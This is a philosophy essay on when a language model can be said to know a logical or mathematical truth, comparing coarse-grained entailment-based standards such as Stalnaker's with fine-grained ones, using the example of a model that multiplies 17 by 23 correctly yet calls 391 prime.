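# When does a language model know a logical truth? Coarse-grained and fine-grained standards

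## What it means to say that a language model knows a logical truth

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give inconsistent answers to questions in logic and mathematics. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what such a program must do or contain to count as knowing a logical or mathematical truth. A model might correctly answer 391 when a user asks "What is 17 times 23?", but wrongly answer "yes" when asked "Is 391 prime?" in a new conversation. A prime is a whole number above 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself. Since 391 is 17 times 23, it is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Does the model know that 391 is composite?

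On a coarse-grained standard, a system knows whatever its information entails, meaning whatever must be true if the information is true. The model has the information that 17 times 23 is 391, which entails that 391 is composite. So the model knows that 391 is composite, and when it answers "yes" to the question of whether 391 is prime, it fails to express something it knows.

On a fine-grained standard, a system knows a truth only if it represents that truth in a suitable form. Representing 391 as a product is different from representing it as composite. The model's wrong answer is good evidence, though not proof, that it doesn't represent 391 as composite. If it doesn't, it does not know that 391 is composite, even if it is close to working that out.

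The puzzle is older than language models. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker raised it about people, with the numbers 43, 37 and 1591, and the computer scientist Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, retells it. Many people can check that 43 times 37 is 1591, because it equals 40² − 3². Far fewer can answer quickly when someone asks for the prime factors of 1591. Yet the two answers have the same content. Do such people know the prime factors of 1591 or not? (The product 17 times 23 yields to the same trick, as 20² − 3².)

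### Truth, entailment, belief and knowledge

A logical truth is a sentence that holds in every possible case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Truth* (2006) gives a standard example: if no desires are voluntary and some beliefs are desires, then some beliefs are not voluntary. Nearly everyone accepts that such a sentence could not be false, but there is little agreement about what "could" means here. The ancient logician Diodorus took necessity to be truth at all times. Leibniz extended it to other ways the world might have gone, which he called "possible universes", and most contemporary writers follow him. Quine rejected any necessity beyond true generalisations about the actual world.

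For convenience, "logical truth" here covers both sentences that are true because of their form and mathematical truths, such as that 391 is composite. Both kinds are true in every possible case, which causes trouble for theories of knowledge. Many logicians would use the term only for the first kind. The sentence about desires belongs to that kind because it stays true whatever suitable words replace "desire", "belief" and "voluntary".

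A proposition is what a sentence expresses. For example, "snow is white" and its German translation, "Schnee ist weiss", express the same proposition. One proposition entails another when there is no possible case in which the first is true and the second false. Some philosophers take propositions to be structures built out of concepts, much as sentences are built out of words. Others identify a proposition with the set of possible cases in which it is true. On that view, "17 times 23 is 391" and "391 is composite" express the same proposition, since both are true in every case. Much of the disagreement between the two standards comes from this choice.

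To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes two main accounts of belief. Representationalists hold that a believer has something in the head with the right content, ready for use in inference and planning. Dispositionalists hold that belief depends on what the believer does and would do, whatever the internal machinery. One disposition they list is that someone who believes p will tend to accept q when shown that p implies q. If the model accepts that 391 is composite once a user points to the product 17 × 23 = 391, that is a sign that it already believed the product, but much weaker evidence that it already believed 391 is composite.

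On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) starts from this account in asking whether language models know anything. Its experiments concern the belief condition. They treat belief as a matter of degree and examine whether a model's confidence changes with the evidence it receives. Confidence was high when the evidence fitted the question and low when the evidence was irrelevant.

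That test is reasonable for facts about the world, but it works badly for arithmetic. Standard Bayesian theory, on which such tests draw, already gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, so evidence cannot raise it. A logical truth also meets the truth condition for knowledge automatically, which leaves the questions of whether the model believes it and whether that belief is properly supported. Some philosophers, including Schwitzgebel (2008) in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, suggest that knowledge does not even require belief.

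### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of connected simple units in which each connection has a number called a weight. Training gradually adjusts the weights, using an enormous body of text, until the network predicts text well. Further training then enables it to hold a conversation. In ordinary use, the weights stay the same from one question to the next, but the activations, which are the values the units take as an input passes through the network, change with the input.

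A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary, the network computes the probability that it comes next (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). A surrounding program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

The program may always pick the most probable token, or it may sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. Suppose that after "Is 391 prime?" the network gives 0.7 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No". A program that always picks the most probable token will print "Yes" every time, while one that samples will print "No" in about three conversations out of ten. "The model answers yes" therefore describes both a network and a way of choosing tokens, and a single answer may be weak evidence about either.

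Many current models also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because each new token joins the input, the model can draw on what it has already written. To decide whether 391 is prime, it might write that 391 is 400 − 9, that this is (20 − 3)(20 + 3), and that the factors are 17 and 23, after which the question is easy. Millière and Buckner report that intermediate text lets models solve multi-step problems that they cannot solve in a single pass through the network. They also cite evidence that the written steps can be invalid even when the final answer is right, so the text is not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

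### Three things "the model entails it" can mean

The coarse-grained standard rests on entailment, and people who say that a model "entails" a logical truth can have quite different things in mind.

On the most literal reading of the definition, a system with any single piece of information has information that entails every mathematical truth. For example, there is no possible case in which 391 is prime, so there is no possible case in which Paris is in France and 391 is prime. The proposition that Paris is in France therefore entails that 391 is composite. By the same reasoning, it entails Fermat's Last Theorem.

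According to *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, a formal theory of knowledge that accepts this implies that every agent knows every tautology, however long the tautology is and however little memory, time or reasoning ability the agent has. Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for this result and the related result that agents know every consequence of what they know. On this reading, the model's correct multiplication is irrelevant, because it would still "know" that 391 is composite if it had answered 17 times 23 with 401.

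People usually mean, more narrowly, that the truth follows from facts the model has stored. If the weights hold the product 17 times 23 = 391 and the definition of "composite", it takes one step to derive that 391 is composite. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, gives a human parallel from chess. A poor player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend could explain the danger move by move, and no single step would be news to the player. Schwarz concludes that the player had all the information but failed to put it together, which is a problem of access rather than ignorance.

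He sets aside cases in which someone doesn't understand a word. For example, someone who has never learned what "dodecahedron" means might say that they do not know whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces. The 391 example is like the chess game only if the model understands "prime", so we will assume that it defines the word correctly and says that 15 is not prime.

Counting everything that can be derived from a model's stored facts as knowledge is still a generous standard. Aaronson points out that he can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing Fermat's Last Theorem, and the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. Alan Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that all the consequences of a fact come to mind along with it, an assumption he called useful but false. A conclusion follows from its premises whether the derivation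 takes one step or fills a book, but hardly anyone would treat the two cases alike when deciding what a person knows.

Gödel showed that no set of axioms and rules of proof that a machine could list yields all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods. Some truths that hold in every possible case therefore cannot be derived from the axioms a model has stored, even though those axioms entail them in the literal sense.

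The remaining meaning concerns what the model will print. The weights, the question and the procedure for choosing tokens (including any random numbers it uses) together entail the model's answer, so one might say the answer was "in the weights" before anybody asked. That answer need not be true, and it depends on the procedure as well as the weights. The hypothetical model's weights give "yes, 391 is prime" under one procedure, but may give "no" under another that leaves room for a chain of thought.

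The procedure for extracting an answer can also do most of the computation needed to find it. If the procedure runs a separate factoring program and has the model read out the result, we learn almost nothing about the model from the correct answer. A claim that an answer is in the weights is incomplete unless it specifies the procedure and how much the procedure contributes.

Even a genuine procedure can determine an answer without giving us knowledge of it. Aaronson gives the example of the largest known prime, which in 2011 was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than that" picks out exactly one number, and a programmer could write a program guaranteed to find it eventually, but nobody would have called that number the new largest known prime.

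### Standing belief and active judgment

People still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep. This is a standing belief, which is available even when it is not in use. Thinking right now that France has won more medals than Australia is an active judgment. Chalmers (2025) applies this distinction to neural networks in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, where weights would encode standing beliefs and activations active judgments.

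The model's "yes" is evidence about an active judgment in one run of the network, and only indirect evidence about a standing belief. Schwitzgebel describes people who sincerely endorse a claim every time they think about it, but whose habits and spontaneous reactions conflict with it. A model could show a similar split. One could test whether it has a standing belief that 391 is composite by asking it to list the primes between 380 and 400, or to simplify 391/460. If it reliably leaves 391 off the list and reduces the fraction to 17/20, and fails only on the direct question, there is a fair case that it has the standing belief and that the question failed to elicit it. If it fails all of these tasks, the case for the belief rests on the multiplication alone.

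A standing belief need not be stored as a separate record. Aaronson observes that most of his readers have seen before that 91 is composite but may need a moment to recall it, whereas they have almost certainly never encountered the fact that 83,190 is composite but will agree to it at once. Having encountered a fact is therefore different from being ready to affirm it. A language model's weights could likewise hold a particular fact about 391, or a general ability to produce that fact on request, and how far such an ability counts as belief is disputed.

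Chain of thought raises the question of whether a belief belongs to the network or to one conversation in progress. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, let models begin reasoning about a case, split the run into several continuations, and compared the beliefs elicited from each. Beliefs shifted meaningfully during the reasoning. It can therefore make sense to say that a conversation that has reached the factors 17 and 23 contains a judgment that the network does not produce when asked to answer without reasoning first.

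All of this assumes that models have beliefs, which some authors deny. According to Millière and Buckner, sceptics regard attributing beliefs to models as a category error that comes from treating machines as people, or at best as a useful fiction. Others accept that models have internal states that represent the world, but doubt that these are stable enough across different wordings to count as beliefs. By contrast, some philosophers hold that answering a question is already a mental act and implies having beliefs.

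Millière and Buckner argue that a training objective does not fully describe the system that training produces. Their point shows the weakness of a popular sceptical argument, which says that since models were trained to predict the next token, that is all they do.

Smolin and Wilder offer some evidence for describing language models as having beliefs. They asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in each of three fields: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and how social science experiments turned out. They then tested whether a single number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, this number ranked the held-back answers correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. It did much worse for weaker models. But every case concerned something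 that could have gone either way, so none involved a logical truth. If a model gives 391 as the product of 17 and 23 and then calls it prime, no single degree of belief in "391 is composite" would predict its answers well.

We can ask which standard to apply without first settling whether language models have minds. Chalmers proposes to speak of generalised attitudes, a category that includes a thermostat's registering of 60 degrees and leaves open whether the system has a mind. A reader who thinks that only minds believe can replace "belief" with "belief-like state". The hypothetical model has some state that yields 391 as the product of 17 and 23, but it outputs "yes" when asked whether 391 is prime. We still have to decide whether having the state that yields the product is enough for having a belief-like state that 391 is composite.

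## The coarse-grained standard: knowing whatever is entailed

By the coarse-grained standard, a system knows p if p is true in every possible case that its information doesn't rule out. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, calls this the standard model of knowledge. Belief works the same way, except that the system's beliefs rule out the cases, and those beliefs may be wrong.

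When a working thermostat registers 60 degrees, its information rules out every case in which the room is at some other temperature. In all the remaining cases the room is warmer than 50 degrees, so the thermostat knows that the room is warmer than 50 degrees. It is raining in only some of those cases, so the thermostat doesn't know whether it is raining. "Knows" here means only that the thermostat's state carries the information.

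### What follows from the definition

Let I be the set of cases that the system's information leaves open. If a proposition is the set of cases in which it is true, then the system knows P exactly when every case in I is also in P (I ⊆ P).

It follows that knowledge is closed under entailment. Suppose the system knows P and Q, which together entail R. Every case in I is in both P and Q, because the system knows both. Every case in both P and Q is in R, by the definition of entailment. So every case in I is in R, and the system knows R. The proof works for any number of premises, however long a derivation of R would be.

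Equivalent propositions are also identical. If P and Q are true in exactly the same cases, they are the same set of cases, so knowing P is knowing Q. All mathematical truths are true in every case, so Fermat's Last Theorem is the same proposition as "391 is composite".

A logical truth is true in every possible case, so it is the set of all cases. Every set of cases, including I, is a subset of that set, so the system knows every logical truth.

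That last proof uses no facts about the system, so it applies even to the thermostat, which by this standard knows Fermat's Last Theorem. It also applies to any two language models. Even if one can solve research problems and the other cannot add, both count as knowing every mathematical truth, so the standard cannot rank their mathematical knowledge. It can still rank their knowledge of geography, because there are possible cases in which Canberra is not the capital of Australia, and a model's information may or may not rule these out.

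The coarse-grained standard also rules out ordinary mathematical mistakes. "391 is prime" is true in no possible case, so the proposition it expresses is the empty set. A system could believe it only if its beliefs ruled out every case, and then it would believe every proposition. Speaks (2007), in *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions*, infers from this view that no one has ever held a false mathematical belief. So when our hypothetical model answers "yes" to "Is 391 prime?", its answer cannot express a belief that 391 is prime.

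Speaks also derives closure another way. If P entails Q, then P is true in exactly the same cases as "P and Q", so on the coarse-grained standard they are the same proposition. Anyone who believes P therefore believes "P and Q", and presumably anyone who believes "P and Q" believes Q. Hence anyone who believes P believes Q. To block the conclusion, one has to deny either that equivalent propositions are identical or that believing a conjunction involves believing each part. On fine-grained standards, equivalent propositions can differ. Soysal, as we will see, instead denies that anyone who believes a conjunction must believe each part.

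### Stalnaker's argument

Robert Stalnaker knew that the definition had these consequences and defended it anyway, most fully in his 1984 book *Inquiry*. He wanted to explain how a physical thing can represent the world at all, and to do so without assuming that it has sentences in its head. His argument, which Stanley, in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, sets out in detail, goes roughly as follows:

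1. What makes a state a particular belief is what the state indicates about the world and what it disposes the believer to do.
2. What a state indicates depends only on which possibilities it distinguishes.
3. What a state disposes the believer to do also depends only on which possibilities it distinguishes.
4. So the content of a belief is a set of possibilities.

This approach is attractive for comparing a person with a language model, or two models with different designs, because it allows them to have the same beliefs even if they store them in completely different forms.

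Many philosophers reject the opening premise because it leaves the form of a representation out of the account of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Two-Dimensional Semantics*, many theorists think that sets of possible cases are too coarse, and that we may need syntactic or conceptual structure to capture the apparent difference between logically equivalent claims. Stanley describes the drawback of adding structure, which is that if ways of thinking are expressions in an inner language, our everyday talk of belief depends on an unsettled hypothesis about the brain. I think this drawback is smaller for language models.

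 Researchers can inspect a network's weights and activations directly, although working out what they represent is difficult.

The premise about indication works well for ordinary facts. A state indicates p if, under optimal conditions, the system would be in that state only if p were true. A tree has forty rings only if it is forty years old, and therefore more than thirty, so the rings indicate both facts. If p and q are true in the same cases, no state can indicate one without indicating the other. Stanley points out that this seems to presuppose that facts are coarse-grained. Someone who thinks that Fermat's Last Theorem is a different fact from the fact that 391 is composite has no reason to accept the premise.

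Indication also cannot explain why one state rather than another is the belief that 391 is composite. Since 391 is composite in every case, whatever state a system is in, it is in that state only if 391 is composite. The forty rings meet this condition too. Every state therefore indicates that 391 is composite, along with every other logical truth. In *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Tang (2023) derive omniscience from this part of Stalnaker's account alone, showing that the believer always believes what is necessary and never believes what is impossible.

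Stalnaker's premise about action rests on his account of belief. To believe p is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if p and your other beliefs were true. For example, if you want bread and believe that the shop is open, you go to the shop. You have to distinguish cases in which it is open from cases in which it is closed, but it doesn't matter whether you do so in English, in German or with a mental picture.

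Bjerring and Tang report a good counterexample from the philosopher Hartry Field. One person believes that a 60-degree angle can be trisected with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge, and another believes that a certain map needs more than four colours. Both beliefs are impossible, so on Stalnaker's view they have the same content, the empty set of possibilities. Yet the two people are disposed to act differently, since the first reaches for a compass and the second for coloured pencils.

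Soysal finds a related problem with ordinary beliefs. Suppose she believes that there is dessert in the fridge and that someone was elected President. On Stalnaker's account, having the dessert belief means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if there were dessert in the fridge and all her other beliefs were true. Those other beliefs include the one about the President, so the account describes the same situation and the same dispositions for both beliefs. But surely only one of them explains why she goes to the fridge.

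Stalnaker admitted that the examples look like refutations. He wrote that if he had proposed the definition only as a way to organise intuitions, it should be replaced. But he also had an argument for it, so he thought it worth trying to explain the examples away. Soysal notes that Stalnaker later acknowledged that his account of belief does not strictly entail that contents are sets of possibilities.

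### The metalinguistic reply

According to Stalnaker, someone who seems ignorant of a logical truth is really ignorant about words. Schwarz gives the example of walking around in a T-shirt, confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, but saying, "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit." The two temperatures are the same, so he knows it is warmer than that temperature, but he doesn't know that "50 degrees Fahrenheit" refers to it.

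Stalnaker treats mathematics in the same way. Everyone knows the one necessary proposition, but not everyone knows that the sentence "391 is composite" expresses it. What the sentence expresses is contingent, because people could have used the word "composite" to mean prime. The sentence expresses a falsehood in some possible cases, and a system's information may not rule them out. Soysal observes that this gives us as many different things to know in mathematics as there are mathematical sentences.

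The reply therefore lets us rank language models again. Two models cannot differ in whether they know the necessary proposition, but one may recognize more sentences as expressing it. The reply also explains our model's wrong answer as a false belief about the sentence "391 is prime" rather than an impossible belief about the number.

This diagnosis is clearly right for some sentences. Stanley discusses Stalnaker's example "An ophthalmologist is an eye doctor", which is news only to someone who doesn't know what "ophthalmologist" means. The diagnosis is less natural for "Hesperus is Phosphorus", which uses two names for Venus, one for its appearance in the evening and one for its appearance in the morning. Someone who learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus seems to learn some astronomy. Stalnaker answered that the information can be about both words and the solar system.

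One might similarly object that a person who factors 391 learns about a number, not about English. Soysal is not persuaded, because she favours a view, going back to Rudolf Carnap, on which mathematical inquiry consists in finding out whether sentences follow from axioms or from rules that fix the meanings of words. On that view, it is not a problem that mathematical discoveries concern sentences.

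### Where the reply runs into closure

A more serious problem is that people can know everything relevant about the words and still be ignorant. Schwarz describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b is 10a + b, which equals 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. For example, 57 is 45 + 12, and 12 is divisible by 3, so 57 is too.

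Schwarz says that no step in this explanation gave his daughter new information, even if we take the information to be about words. She already knew how two-digit numerals work and that nine of anything divides by 3. Stalnaker could say that she had not known that the sentence stating the rule was true. But she already knew that the sentence at each step was true, and together those facts entail that the sentence stating the rule is true. By the same closure principle that ruled out ignorance about numbers, she already knew that as well.

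The metalinguistic reply has trouble explaining the mistake of the poor chess player from the previous section, who allowed checkmate in two. The player could see the board and knew how the pieces move. No word was unfamiliar, and the player might not have been thinking in words at all. The reply was also designed for ignorance of necessary truths, but the player missed an ordinary consequence of the rules and of where the pieces happened to be. The philosopher Mark Jago has made a similar complaint about winning strategies in chess.

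Field and others have argued that the problem is quite general, because the truth of the sentence follows from linguistic facts that the subject knows. Suppose the model knows that "391 is composite" means that 391 is composite. Since 391 is composite in every possible case, the sentence is true in every case in which it means that. So what the model knows about the sentence's meaning entails that the sentence is true, and by closure the model knows that it is true. Speaks makes this argument about Fermat's Last Theorem. If it works, anyone who understood the statement of the theorem knew that it was true, even in the more than three centuries before it was proved.

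According to Soysal, defenders of Stalnaker should answer this version by denying that an ordinary speaker knows, in the required sense, what the sentence means. At best, the speaker knows that the sentence "'391 is composite' means that 391 is composite" is true. One can know this without understanding the quoted words. For example, someone who has never learned what a dodecahedron is can still accept the sentence "'Dodecahedron' means dodecahedron".

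This answer doesn't help with a version of the problem that Stalnaker raised in *Inquiry*. Suppose a student knows that each axiom of a logical system expresses a truth, and that the rules of inference, when applied to sentences that express truths, yield only sentences that also express truths. Both are contingent facts about words, and a student can learn them from a textbook. Together they entail, for every theorem of the system, that the theorem expresses a truth. By closure, the student knows this of every theorem. Stalnaker denied that he had such knowledge himself, writing, "But of course I know no such thing."

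The same is true of 391. The meanings of the ten digits, the rule for reading them in a row and the definition of "composite" determine which numerals name composite numbers. By this standard, a model that knows these rules would know whether any numeral, even one with a thousand digits, names a composite number. It would know that 391 is composite because its axioms prove this, but it might not know truths that its axioms do not prove.

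Stalnaker responds that minds are fragmented, so the axioms may be in one part and the rules in another. Soysal replies that a student can have all the axioms and rules in view on one sheet of paper and still not find the proof.

### Soysal's computational version

Soysal's own solution is to keep the metalinguistic reply and give up closure. In her initial version, a system knows that a sentence S expresses a truth if and only if it meets two conditions:

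- Its information rules out every case in which S does not express a truth.
- It has an algorithm that reliably outputs "True" when someone asks for the truth-value of S, within a limit R on time, attention and other resources.

The student with the sheet of axioms meets the information condition for every theorem, but the algorithm condition only for theorems they can prove or recall within the limit. So the student can know the axioms without knowing everything that follows from them. For belief, Soysal drops reliability and requires only that the system would have the information under normal conditions.

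She allows many kinds of algorithm. Someone who knows that 1,001 is composite may be able to factor it quickly, or may have memorised a list of multiples of 11. The method needs to be reliable only for sentences of a suitable type, so someone can know that 90 is composite using a method that works only for certain numbers with an even last digit, even if they have no way to test an arbitrary number.

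Answering "True" is a narrow test, though, and a system might fail it because it has no desire to answer correctly. Soysal therefore uses a broader test, which requires the system to have an algorithm that, within the same limit, reliably produces behaviour that would satisfy its desires in tasks related to S. These tasks can include using S as a premise in a further proof. For "391 is composite", they might include the indirect tests from the previous section, such as leaving 391 off a list of primes. Our model might pass those tests but fail the direct question. Whether it knows the truth then depends on which tasks count, and Soysal allows that this may vary with context.

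Soysal extends the idea to all knowledge by attaching a set of tasks to each proposition. Let B be the proposition that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, and let T be a difficult theorem, read as a claim about a sentence. Since B entails T, B is the same set of cases as "B and T". So, oddly, a student who knows B knows "B and T" but may not know T. Soysal accepts this. She adds that when we say a student "knows the basics and the theorem", we attribute both sets of abilities, so what we say can be false even though the student knows the single proposition "B and T".

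The resulting standard of knowledge is hard to call coarse-grained. Soysal still identifies contents with sets of possibilities, but having the information is no longer enough for knowing. In mathematics, anyone with the basic linguistic rules already has the information, so what one competent speaker knows and another doesn't depends almost entirely on her requirement about ability.

### Does the reply fit a system trained only on text?

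The metalinguistic reply suits language models better than people in one respect. A text-only model takes in and produces strings of words, so when it gets 391 wrong, we can say that it has misjudged a sentence without having to say that it has any view about numbers.

The comparison with Fahrenheit is weaker. We believe that Schwarz knows how warm it is because he has gone out in a T-shirt. He can register the temperature without relying on the words he is unsure of. A model trained only on text cannot feel or measure the temperature, so it can only use different words. It might recommend a T-shirt for a day at 10 degrees Celsius and a coat for a day at 50 degrees Fahrenheit. We could then say that it has the information under one description but not the other. With 391, however, the other description is "17 times 23", and the model already accepts that 17 times 23 is 391 and can define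 "composite". It has every linguistic fact it needs, so failing to recognize that 391 is composite is still a failure of closure.

Training fits such a model's weights to text, so its states most directly indicate what people write. People mostly write true things about arithmetic, which gives the model an indirect connection to the truth. But suppose that nearly every text in the training data wrongly called 391 prime. A model that had learned perfectly from those texts would answer "yes" when asked whether 391 is prime, and its answer would accurately indicate what people write. On Stalnaker's account, we can't tell whether the model has a false belief about what "391 is prime" expresses or a true belief about how people use that sentence until we specify what the normal conditions for a language model are.

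Some sceptics would say that a model trained only on text doesn't know what any of its words mean. If they are right, the model is equally ignorant of what "2 + 2 = 4" and "391 is composite" express, so ignorance of meaning can't explain why it gets the first right and the second wrong. If the model does know the linguistic rules, Stalnaker's problem about axioms and rules applies to it. Either way, the difference between the two sentences has to come from something else, and the amount of computation each requires is an obvious candidate.

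### Closure as a requirement

So far closure has been a gift: a system that knows p gets everything p entails for free. One can also treat it as a requirement, so that a system doesn't count as believing p until it believes everything p entails. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, do this in one of five definitions of knowledge that they adapt to language models. They say that a model believes p, in the ordinary sense, if it assigns high confidence to p compared with the alternatives. It believes p in a stronger sense, which they write as "belief+", if:

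- it believes p;
- it believes every q that follows logically from p;
- it believes no q that entails that p is false.

On this definition, a model knows p if p is true and the model believes p in the strong sense. The idea comes from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who argued that knowledge is merely true belief but that a belief must belong to a coherent system of beliefs.

If closure is a gift, our model knows that 391 is composite because it knows that 17 times 23 is 391. But if closure is a requirement, the model doesn't even know that 17 times 23 is 391, because it doesn't believe that 391 is composite. It also seems to believe that 391 is prime, which entails that 17 times 23 is not 391.

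Fierro and colleagues illustrate their definition with a small test of whether Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct knew that platypuses are mammals. They told the model to aim to be truthful and always chose the most probable token. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur, which the researchers count as a consequence of their being mammals. But it also said that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. From these last two answers, Fierro and colleagues concluded that the model believed "Platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not", which entails that platypuses are not mammals. So, by their strong definition, the model did not know that platypuses are mammals.

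This is not a convincing contradiction. "Mammals do not lay eggs" is naturally read as a generalisation that allows exceptions, like "birds fly". It rules out egg-laying mammals only if it means that no mammal ever lays eggs. When the researchers asked the model to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals, it wrote that platypuses lay eggs, unlike most other mammals, and that they belong to a group of mammals that does. That suggests it never held the strict generalisation. The case against the model also depends on joining two separate answers into one belief, since neither alone entails that platypuses are not mammals.

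The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one proposition for each condition about consequences, and that a proper test would sample many more. An arithmetical proposition such as "391 is prime" would be a cleaner test because it allows no exceptions.

### Could any finite system pass?

If we take the definition literally, no language model could believe anything in the strong sense. As we saw, even the belief that Paris is in France entails every truth of arithmetic, so a model with that belief would have to believe all of them. It also could not believe any arithmetical falsehood, because such a falsehood is true in no case and so entails everything, including that Paris is not in France. But a language model is a computer program, and Gödel's result, described in the previous section, shows that no program can list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing a falsehood.

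Even if we read "follows logically" more narrowly, to cover only what follows from the form of a sentence, the belief about Paris still entails every tautology, however long. The standard way to check whether a sentence is a tautology is to try every combination of true and false for its basic parts. With 300 parts there are 2^300 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No known method avoids this kind of growth in every case. Some tautologies are also too long for a given model to read.

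People would fail as well. By the same definition, anyone who has made a sincere error in long division has no strong beliefs about Paris or anything else for as long as the error lasts. Fierro and colleagues say that someone who believes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, cannot also believe that 1 + 1 = 3, which sounds reasonable because the mistake is so basic.

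In practice, researchers can check only a sample of consequences, so they can show that a model fails the definition, by finding one clear error, but not that it meets it. Fierro and colleagues also offer a weaker definition, based on the work of J. L. Austin, on which a model needs to get only the relevant consequences right, and only with high probability (for example, above 0.95). They judge that Llama-3 does know that platypuses are mammals in this weaker sense, because its claim that mammals do not lay eggs is true of most mammals. This requirement is far more sensible, but it needs an account of which consequences are relevant. For "17 times 23 is 391", they presumably include the fact that 391 is composite but not Fermat's Last Theorem.

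### What philosophers and computer scientists accept

Fierro and colleagues also asked 105 people which definitions of knowledge they accepted. About half considered themselves philosophers and 36 per cent computer scientists. Respondents rated each definition from 1 to 5. In the table, ratings of 4 or 5 count as agreement and ratings of 1 or 2 as disagreement.

| Knowledge is ... | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
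|---|---|---|
| true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| whatever is in the system's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| true belief reached through intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| belief that leads to correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

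The two groups also disagreed about language models. When asked whether the models of the time knew anything, 54 per cent of philosophers said no and 11 per cent said yes. Among computer scientists, 31 per cent said no and 34 per cent said yes. More people in both groups thought that language models could know things in theory (24 per cent of philosophers and 55 per cent of computer scientists). A minority of each group ruled out knowledge in non-human things generally (22 per cent of philosophers and 7 per cent of computer scientists).

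The respondents were volunteers found largely through mailing lists and university contacts, so the percentages are a rough guide to opinion in either field. They don't measure opinion about closure because, to keep the survey short, the researchers left it out of the true-belief definition they showed respondents. So the computer scientists who agreed that knowledge is true belief were not agreeing that a model must believe everything that follows from what it knows.

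## Fine-grained standards: representing the truth in the right way

On a fine-grained standard, a system can know one truth without knowing another that holds in exactly the same cases. Philosophers call a notion that allows such differences "hyperintensional". With such a standard, we can say that our hypothetical model knows that 17 times 23 is 391 but doesn't know that 391 is composite. To apply the standard, we need to know what representing 391 as composite involves. Accounts of this differ, and on some of them the model does know that 391 is composite.

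### Stored sentences and structured propositions

The simplest account treats knowledge as a list of sentences. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, call this the syntactic approach. Each world w has a set of sentences C(w), and the system knows a sentence φ at w exactly when φ is in C(w). If the model's list includes "17 times 23 is 391" but not "391 is composite", the model knows the first sentence but not the second.

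Since any set of sentences can serve as the list, a system could also know that Jones and Smith are both late without knowing that Jones is late. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) reject this result in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*. In their view, anyone who knows that both are late already knows that Jones is, without needing to infer it. We could require the list to include both halves of every conjunction on it, but they object that such requirements are either ad hoc or conflict with the idea that contents are as fine-grained as sentences.

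The computer scientist Kurt Konolige gave a rule for filling in the list. His systems start with a stock of sentences and know whatever they can derive from it using fixed rules. These rules may be too weak to derive everything that logically follows from the stock. If a model starts with "17 times 23 is 391" and its rules lead from there to "391 is composite", it knows both. It also knows everything else the rules lead to, however long the derivation.

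Structured propositions, unlike sentences, do not belong to any language. On a view that goes back to Bertrand Russell, the proposition that 391 is composite has two parts, the number 391 and the property of being composite. The French sentence "391 est composé" expresses the same proposition because its words refer to the same number and property. "17 times 23 is 391" expresses a different proposition, whose parts include 17, 23 and multiplication. The model can therefore know the product without knowing that 391 is composite.

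It is harder to say whether a word and its definition contribute the same part. If "composite" and "the product of two smaller whole numbers" contribute the same property, anyone who knows that 391 is the product of two smaller whole numbers already knows that it is composite. If they contribute different parts, someone could know that 391 is such a product without knowing that it is composite.

### Awareness

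Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern kept possible worlds but added a filter. Each world w has a set A(w) of sentences that the system is aware of. The system knows φ at w if and only if:

- φ is true at every world that the system considers possible;
- φ is in A(w).

If the worlds obey arithmetic, every mathematical truth meets the condition about worlds, so awareness alone determines which ones the system knows. Logicians often take awareness to mean having the relevant concepts. Our model can define "composite" and says that 15 is not prime, so it has the concepts, and on this reading it knows that 391 is composite whatever it answers. Jago (2024) points out in *Belief in Truthmaker Semantics* that an agent who is aware of every sentence is fully omniscient on Fagin and Halpern's account. We could instead leave "391 is composite" out of A(w) because the model gets it wrong, but then A(w) is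 just another list of sentences, with no explanation of why those sentences are on it.

*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) describes another problem, using a geometry exam that asks whether angle x in a diagram is 30 degrees. One student can't complete the proof because she isn't aware that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles opposite it. But what she knows entails the answer, and the question makes her aware of it, so by Fagin and Halpern's definition she knows that x is 30 degrees.

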